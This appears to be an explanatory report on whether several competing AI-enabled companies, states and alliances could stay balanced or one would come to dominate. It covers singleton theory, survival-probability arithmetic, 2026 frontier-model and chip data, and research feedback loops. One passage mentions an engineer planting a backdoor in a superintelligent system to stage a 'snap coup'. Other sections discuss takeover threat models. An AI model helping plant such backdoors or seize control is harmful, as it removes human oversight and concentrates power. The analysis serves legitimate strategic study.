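# Many competing AI-enabled institutions: whether the balance lasts or one comes to dominate

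## The scenario and what "stable" means

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, a scenario is multipolar if several actors hold comparable power and none can impose its will on all the others, and unipolar if one actor can. An actor is an institution (a company, a state or an alliance) that directs its own advanced AI and makes its own strategic decisions. These terms come from international relations. Writers on AI adopted them largely because they worried that an institution whose AI speeds up its research, production and weapons development might leave all the others behind for good. But AI could also raise the capabilities of several institutions at once, in a period called liftoff in this report. It is an open question whether the balance among them would then last.

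Imagine seven institutions in some year of such a liftoff. Two are large states with their own AI programmes. One is an alliance of smaller states that have pooled their data centres. The other four are companies based in different countries. Their AI systems do most of the companies' research and run a large share of their customers' factories and network defences. The first institution to reach any new capability has it about four months before the last. Each can hurt any other by withholding chips or software or by breaking into its networks, and the states can also use force. None could expect the other six to obey its orders.

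The scenario has seven actors only if each makes its own strategic decisions. If one of the states can take over two of the companies by decree whenever it likes, those two do not, and the count is five, although nobody's technology has changed. Some writers count AIs instead of institutions. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define a unipolar scenario as a future shaped by a single extremely powerful artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and a multipolar one as a future shaped by several. The two counts agree only while institutions direct their AI. Seven institutions that all depended on one AI with plans of its own would be multipolar only if we counted institutions rather than AIs.

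*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides futures into two types, one in which a single AI controls everything and one with a "stable-ish equilibrium" among many. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the same contrast as a spectrum. At one end, a global authority runs a single AI and keeps order by surveillance. At the other, many AIs, people and hybrids cooperate under shared norms. An arrangement with a few governmental bodies might fall somewhere in between, and the seven institutions belong in that middle range.

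The scenario assumes five to fifty actors. No study found so far establishes that range, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model has only two AIs. The number of actors matters because the number of pairs grows faster. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* actors, so 5 actors form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. If every pair independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a clash bad enough to upset the whole order, five actors face a yearly risk of about 1% and fifty face about 71%. The second figure is surely too high for any real world of fifty actors, where most pairs would have little to fight about and few clashes would spread. Having more actors also makes conquest harder, since a would-be conqueror among fifty must overcome forty-nine matched rivals instead of four.

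Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another reason why the number of AIs matters. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that it shares them, while in a large population about a tenth will. If each AI's values are independent of the others', the chance that at least one shares humanity's values is 41% among five AIs and over 99% among fifty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes are safer, but concede that persistent war between AIs could reverse this conclusion. The independence assumption is weak here too, because developers who use similar methods and data would probably make similar mistakes. One friendly AI among fifty may also have little influence.

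### Victory and agreement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that what counts as such a lead depends on the situation, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Several of the seven institutions might be able to ruin each other without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage.

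A group that gains a decisive advantage might not use it to entrench itself. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how AI might rearrange the power of nations, a state reaches superintelligence first and uses it to give all humans a roughly equal say over the future. The author does not expect such restraint to be common, and finds it implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves.

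Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the second term, singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour each other and punish defectors. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

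This breadth is useful for Bostrom's purpose but can mislead anyone asking who ends up in charge. Suppose one of the four companies disables the military and AI capacity of the other six institutions and dictates terms to them. Now suppose instead that all seven sign a treaty that creates a council, give it control of the most advanced AI, and let it enforce its decisions against any member. Both outcomes are singletons, and both end the competition. In the first, dominance by victory, the world is unipolar and the winner can revoke any say its six former rivals have. In the second, unity by agreement, no member can impose its will on the rest, and each keeps whatever share in decisions it bargained for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme in which one country, one company or even one person might hold almost all global power. Victory could lead there directly,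 while a treaty could do so only if somebody later took control of the council.

The literature does not always use these labels according to this distinction. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classes as "multipolar" a scenario in which the nuclear states move all frontier AI work into one data-centre complex and build a single superintelligence to please all their governments. By Bostrom's definition, that is a singleton or close to it. The post gives rough guesses of about 17% for a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The 25% includes mergers of this kind, so it is not an estimate of the chance that independent rivals will continue to coexist.

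Some cases fall between victory and agreement. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AIs might gain and keep power, considers a weaker AI that negotiates its surrender. If the weaker AI controls 30% of the pair's combined resources, the stronger one might change its own goals to devote between 0% and 30% of those resources to the weaker one's aims. The result would range from a conquest without fighting at 0% to a merger at 30%.

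### Bostrom's two questions

Bostrom considers the number of powers at two different times. He first asks whether one project will get so far ahead during the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that it gains a decisive strategic advantage. As a first approximation, he compares the length of the transition with the gap between projects. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader has probably finished before anyone else starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects can plausibly go through it at the same time. The scenario of matched institutions assumes that no project gains a decisive strategic advantage during the transition.

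Whether a singleton forms later, from a multipolar start, remains open. Bostrom names three routes. A second technological transition, steeper than the first relative to the pace of events around it, might give one of the surviving powers the advantage that none gained in the first. Groups whose members are all committed to a common goal might avoid the inefficiencies that now limit large organisations, and so grow far larger. Either of these routes could end in victory for one side. In the third, the powers might unite by agreement from the outset, through a treaty.

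People who quote Bostrom's forecast often drop this distinction. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and in 2005 he thought it more likely true than not. The hypothesis covers every kind of singleton, so a person could accept it and still expect no conqueror. Bostrom's main historical reason for it is the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but it is limited evidence for the final step, because every unit in the series still had rivals outside it. He also notes that wider use of cryptography might work against a singleton, because it makes strong central control harder. The best-known dissenter is the economist Robin Hanson. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,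 calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

### What "temporary" and "eventually" mean

Saying that a balance will "eventually" fail doesn't specify when, so a balance that lasts three centuries counts as temporary, just like one that lasts three years. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* avoids this problem by setting a time horizon. It counts an outcome as multipolar if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of the 21st century. Another approach is to ask how likely the balance is to end in any given year if it has lasted until then.

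If that yearly risk, *h*, never changes, the chance that the balance lasts *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of lasting from 2026 to the end of the century is about 22%, and the chance of lasting 500 years is negligible. The 2% is only an illustration, but with any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time, more slowly if the risk is smaller.

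If the yearly risk falls fast enough, though, the balance has a chance of lasting forever. Suppose the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth each year. The sum of all the yearly risks is then 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. Because this total is finite, the chance of survival levels off above zero, in this case at about 67%. A risk that falls more slowly may not have this property. If the risk is 2% divided by the number of the year (2%, 1%, two-thirds of 1% and so on), the total grows without limit and the balance is certain to end at some point, although it still has about a 75% chance of surviving a million years.

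| Yearly risk that the balance ends | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 36% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 2%, shrinking by a twentieth each year | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | 91% | 87% | 0% |
| Unknown: either 0% or 4%, equally likely | 56% | 50% | 50% |

The last row represents a forecaster who does not know whether the balance is sound. She gives even odds to a world in which it cannot fail and one in which it has a 4% chance of failing each year. Her average risk for the first year is 2%, as in the first row, but she gives the balance a much better chance of lasting 50 years. Her estimate of the annual risk also falls with each year that passes without a failure, even though neither world has become safer. So a forecaster who is unsure whether a balance is fragile or solid should not simply average the two risks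 and compound the result.

The inference that multipolarity "must end some day", with one power on top from then on, therefore needs two premises. The first is that the yearly risk of multipolarity ending does not fall towards zero fast enough for the sum of those risks to stay finite. The second is that dominance, once reached, is permanent. If it isn't, a new balance may follow even if the present one is bound to fail. For example, if multipolarity had a 2% chance of ending each year and dominance had a 1% chance of breaking up, the world would be multipolar for about a third of the long run.

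Even together, the two premises do not show that the balance will end in one actor's victory, because the yearly risk is the sum of the risks of different endings. Suppose the constant 2% consists of 1% for catastrophe, 0.5% for agreement and 0.5% for victory, and that each of these is final. The balance is then certain to end eventually, but the chance that it ends in one actor's victory is only a quarter.

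Writers disagree about whether a singleton would be permanent. *Paths to singleton* assumes that an established singleton is stable because it would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful rival. The essay also assumes that agents have definite goals and that agents with the same goals coordinate almost as one, which rules out most of the ways a ruling institution could break up from within. Bostrom is more cautious, saying that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Part of this stability comes from his definition, under which an agency counts as a singleton only if it can prevent threats to its own supremacy, so a state that had merely beaten its rivals might not qualify.

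*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) doubts that the winner of an AI race could maintain internal control. Whoever controls a superintelligent system could override any political or military authority, so an engineer who planted a backdoor in it might carry out a "snap coup". This is a good reason to doubt that the winning government would stay in power, but a weaker reason to expect multipolarity to return. A successful coup would give the same system to a new owner, and the world would remain unipolar unless the struggle split control of the system between factions or gave the defeated actors time to rebuild.

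## How close the leading AI institutions are today

In the imagined liftoff, about four months separated the first of the seven institutions from the last. The real leading institutions of 2026 are nearly as close in their models, but much further apart in the chips, capital and revenue behind them.

### Who leads, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

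Companies hold the lead for longer than models do, because a company often overtakes its own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 displaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had taken the lead for the first time since 2024, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro leads again by 0.3 points. The uncertainty range around each of these scores is more than ten points wide, so the two models are better described as level.

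| Developer | Country | Best model by mid-June 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
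| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The number of developers "near the frontier" depends heavily on the cutoff. Four developers, all American, are within 8 points of the leader. Seven are within 10 points, and at least nine are within 12.5, four of them Chinese. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes several organisations in each country competing near the frontier. Europe has little presence there. Epoch AI's table includes a model from the French company Mistral but has no score for it, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts three notable European models in 2024, compared with forty American and fifteen Chinese.

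Closeness can also be measured by how long followers take to match the leader's capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Open-weight models also trail closed ones. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify an open-weight model because its developer releases the weights (the numbers that training produces), whereas the owner of a closed model only sells access to it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 index points. The same gap in points can correspond to a different gap in time. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

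The lag also varies with the test. In cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Even for a single model, the choice of index can double the lag. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal tracker by yaroslavvb (2026). On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 reached a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

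Trailing the leaders by a few months may no longer keep AI developers out of the market. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. But they claim that two open models from mid-2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

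### What the scores leave out

All these figures are for models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's table of scores also lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", marked as unreleased and without a score. A developer's unreleased models may be much better than its released ones.

OpenAI's o3 gives an idea of how long such a model can remain unreleased. Epoch AI dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024, three days after o1 took the lead, and its release to 16 April 2025. OpenAI therefore already had o1's successor throughout the 98 days that o1 led the index. The released version may have differed from the announced one, but the wait of nearly four months is as long as the whole open-weight lag.

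The balance of power depends on the lag between the models that institutions have, including unreleased ones. This true lag equals the lag between public releases, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is four months, but the leader waits five months before releasing a model and the follower waits only one, the true lag is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months. If the leader waits one month and the follower five, the true lag is zero. No one can use a public index to distinguish these two cases, and a leader that uses its hidden model for research benefits from it before release.

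Even for released models, the scores are imperfect measures of capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are, and that old scores shift a little whenever it fits the index to new results. An average over benchmarks may also hide a decisive advantage. Two institutions with equal scores would not be evenly matched if one could break into the other's networks at will.

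### Chips, capital and revenue

Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI division 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's total could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The totals also change fast, with OpenAI's growing about seventeenfold in two years.

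To judge how concentrated such holdings are, it helps to convert them into an effective number of actors. If the actors' shares of the total are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two chips picked at random belong to the same actor. Five actors with equal shares give an effective number of exactly 5. With shares of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10%, the sum is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the effective number is 1/0.26, or about 3.8, so the five actors are about as concentrated as four equal ones. But the formula can mislead about dominance. One actor with 51% and forty-nine with 1% each also give about 3.8, even though the largest actor has more chips than all the others combined.

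The five American developers account for roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10% of the computing power they use between them, which gives an effective number of 4.5 developers. By this measure they are well matched. The figure leaves out the Chinese developers, which Epoch AI had not yet covered when it published *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

Counting by country gives a very different result. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. No matter how the remaining 18% is divided among other countries, the effective number of countries is between 1.8 and 1.9. Customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so location is an imperfect guide to control. The same paper finds that Britain, Germany and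 Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Segal puts it at 15% of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data on computing clusters as a lower bound. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. That implies a Chinese total of about two million, not much more than OpenAI alone uses.

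Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought in ten times Huawei's domestic supply of usable memory, the company would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. The United States could narrow the gap much faster by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028.

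Money is at least as concentrated. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Those two companies take 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, though that figure leaves out giants such as Google. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. The same money goes further in China, where an AI engineer earns about $57,000 a year according to Fortune (2026), but lower salaries are of limited help to a company that cannot buy enough chips.

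Models can be close even when their inputs are far apart, partly because it takes fewer resources to reach a level that someone else has already reached. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 have almost the same index score. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model, against a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation.

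Another part of the explanation is that chip owners do not yet devote most of their chips to the race between AI developers. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. All five American developers together use 6.1 million, roughly three-tenths of the total. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers or to the systems that choose advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a range from a third to two-thirds. Google could therefore roughly double DeepMind's computing power without buying a chip, if it were willing to drop its cloud customers and take chips from its other products. Today's near-parity between models reflects how much computing power these companies choose to use for them as well as how much they have.

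### Who is really independent

Several of the nine developers in the table may not count as separate actors, because they depend on others for things they could not quickly replace.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend most immediately on the companies that rent them computing power, because they own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google and SpaceX also run laboratories that compete with Anthropic. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This gives them leverage, though they would lose large customers by using it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning more of their computing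 power. Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026, which would make it less dependent on renting from Google, though it would still rely on Google to supply the chips.

The cloud companies depend on a few chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia and its competitors draw on the same strained supply of advanced chip manufacturing, memory and packaging, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks. A break in that supply would hurt everyone, but not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. A supply break would also take effect more slowly than the loss of a cloud contract, because a company that owns its chips can keep using them for years after the last delivery, while a company that rents may lose all access on the day its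 contract ends.

States have power over all of these companies. Segal argues that China's Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, even where their interests differ. If so, the four Chinese developers in the table may count as one actor in any crisis that the Party cares about. It is less clear how much control the American government has over its companies. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time. Segal adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Many states may therefore not be independent of the companies.

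Such dependence lowers the effective number of institutions. Suppose there are fifty institutions, each with 2% of the world's computing power. If all are independent, the effective number is 50. But if thirty would follow one state's orders in a crisis and fifteen would follow another's, they form two blocs, one with a 60% majority of the computing power and the other with 30%. Five institutions remain independent, and the effective number falls to 2.2.

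Mergers could also shrink the field. SpaceX has already absorbed xAI. If Google bought Anthropic, the effective number of American developers, measured by the computing power they used at the end of 2025, would drop from 4.5 to 3.1. If a government nationalised all five, it would drop to 1. Any count of rivals is therefore best given for a specific situation. For example, there may be nine or more in the market for coding assistants and perhaps two in a war over Taiwan.

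Some states hope to add to that number. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each want an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, data centres or chips, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal doubts that most can succeed if the leading models keep needing huge amounts of energy and capital. His doubt seems reasonable when it comes to building such models, but a country that makes something the leaders cannot do without could still influence what they do.

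### How capabilities spread

Followers keep up partly through diffusion, the spread of capabilities from leaders to the rest. There are five main channels, and each can narrow.

A paper that explains a training method saves its readers the failed experiments that led to it, though they still need the chips to apply it. Ideas spread less when companies keep their methods to themselves. Epoch AI's table includes estimates of the computation that went into DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

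A developer that releases a model's weights gives others a finished product and cannot recall it once they have copied it. Fortune reports that start-ups, universities and medium-sized firms around the world have taken up Chinese open models, while leading companies elsewhere keep their best models closed. Users still need hardware to run open models, but often not much. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Access to new open models depends on the goodwill or commercial strategy of a few developers. Alibaba, long a source of open models, offers its highest-scoring model, Qwen3.7-Max, only as a paid service. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same, open models would lag further behind the frontier even if no laboratory slowed down.

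A developer can also train its model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. It sends the rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives it the results of expensive training for the price of the queries. The rival can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting how much each user can ask, or hiding its model's intermediate reasoning. It cannot prevent distillation entirely while it sells answers to the public, because a patient imitator can spread its questions over many accounts. But distillation cannot begin until the imitator has access to the model, so a developer that delays a release also delays its imitators.

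Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and why. In 2025 Meta went on what Epoch AI calls a massive hiring spree, poaching researchers and paying $15 billion in a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI. By April 2026 its Muse Spark had scored within a fraction of a point of what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored four months earlier. The new staff probably helped, but Meta also had about a million H100-equivalents for them to use, and a poorer company might have got much less from the same people. High pay and borders both limit how much knowledge spreads through hiring. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, but the United States attracts the most talented. If Washington made it harder for them to come, or Beijing made it harder for them to leave, the flow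 of knowledge between the two countries would change quickly.

Theft could move a capability faster than any of these, because a model's weights are files and a copy works as well as the original. Tighter security is the obvious defence, but outsiders would struggle to judge how well it works, because a stolen model that is never released won't appear in any index. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and gets only the current model, not the means of producing the next one. There is better evidence of illicit trade in chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

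A leader could narrow three of these channels by keeping its best models for its own use. Rivals would then have no papers about them to read, no weights to download and no outputs to train on. They would have to hire the leader's staff, steal its files or make the same discoveries themselves. Public indices would leave out these models and continue to compare the ones the leader chose to sell.

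## How a lead in AI research could widen

A developer can keep its best model private and use it to help develop the next one. If the model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further, while a rival four months behind is still using older tools. Whether that four-month lead matters more over time depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

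### The feedback loop

The leader's AI writes code, proposes changes to how models learn, and runs experiments to test them. When an experiment succeeds, the developer can reach the same level of capability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A more efficient developer can train a better model on the chips it already has and run more copies of it. Those copies do more and better research, which can raise efficiency further.

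The artificial workforce in this loop could grow very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. But a larger workforce speeds up progress only if discoveries don't get harder just as quickly.

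Economists usually describe this contest between effort and difficulty with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has algorithmic efficiency *A* improving at a speed of

*dA/dt* = *R*ᵐ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ,

where *R* is research effort. The exponent *m* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent *b* is above 0 if progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*ᵐ/*A*ᵇ, which rises with effort and falls with past success. The ratio *r* = *m*/*b* is the return to research effort. Each doubling of effort buys *r* doublings of efficiency before the growing difficulty brings the growth rate back to where it was.

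Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *A*ᵐ⁻ᵇ. If *r* is above 1, each gain in efficiency adds enough effort to more than offset the added difficulty, and the growth rate rises. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

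Effort need not rise in proportion to efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by how much capability rises with efficiency and by how much research effort rises with capability. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Even an AI that did every research job would not guarantee this, because the returns might be too low. The product could also exceed 1 before full automation, if AI made the remaining human researchers productive enough.

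### What a fixed lag is worth

If a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, four months later, its capability today is what the leader's was four months ago. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore the factor by which the leader's capability has grown in the last four months.

Under exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's research effort to the follower's stays constant, even as the absolute gap widens. If effort grows 25-fold a year, it grows about 2.9-fold every four months, so a leader four months ahead always has about 2.9 times the follower's effort. If growth slows, the ratio shrinks towards 1. It rises only if growth is faster than exponential.

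The simplest case of such growth is a capability proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. For a follower with a lag of *L*, the ratio is

(*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*) = 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

With a four-month lag, the ratio is 1 + 4/12, or 1.33, a year before *T*. One month before *T*, it is 1 + 4/1, or 5.

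| Months before *T* | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5 |

The follower has made no mistakes in these eleven months, and its capability has more than tripled. It falls further behind only because its four-month lag covers more and more progress. To keep the leader's capability at 1.33 times its own, it would have to cut its lag to two months when *T* is six months away and to ten days when *T* is one month away. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this effect, writing that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power.

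Bostrom makes the same point with two phases instead of a smooth curve. In his example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, then only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, three months before its rival enters the fast phase. If the fast phase had come first, the rival would have completed it by month 9 and would have trailed by only part of the slow phase when the leader finished.

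The formula can't hold all the way to *T*, since nothing has infinite capability. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes a curve of this kind from Bostrom's book. On that curve, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months. A real project would run short of chips, electricity, data or undiscovered improvements long before then.

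When the leader slows down, the follower catches up. Suppose the leader in the table stops improving one month before *T*, at a capability of 12. If the follower continues along its own curve, the ratio falls from 5 to 4 after one month, then to 3 and 2, and reaches 1 after four months. A fixed lag therefore gives the leader a large but brief advantage, which becomes lasting only if the leader uses those months to do something its rivals cannot later undo. How much it could do with five times their capability also depends on what the number measures, since five times a rival's research output is not necessarily five times its military strength.

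### Leaks and spies at human speed

Rivals have several ways to shorten their lag, and AI might speed up copying along with everything else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that copying would not keep up. He assumed a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. He put the chance that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, though many people thought such a takeoff would rule one out.

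He argues from history that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If everything happens 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, or about four months if it happens 100 times faster.

A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of everyone else. Its lead depends on how long it can keep them. He expects spying and leaking to go only slightly faster than they do now, because they rely on people who have to win trust, change jobs or get into buildings. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan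 Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also argues that a project wouldn't have to give its secrets away by selling products, because investors or a government could support it for several years.

The numbers support his argument less than they first appear to. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, the four months between the first and last of the seven institutions equal 3 to 33 years of industrial progress. Only the top of that range reaches the thirty years he thinks are enough. In his scenario the leader ends up six months ahead. He compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years, but his multipliers give 5 to 50. The comparison with Germany is also doubtful, because its army needed fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could hardly have supplied.

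Kokotajlo made the most damaging reply to his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 120 discoveries that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 a month. The follower needs four months to catch up. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 a month, and the same 120 discoveries give the leader only a twelve-day lead. The leader would need 1,200 discoveries that the follower lacks to stay four months ahead.

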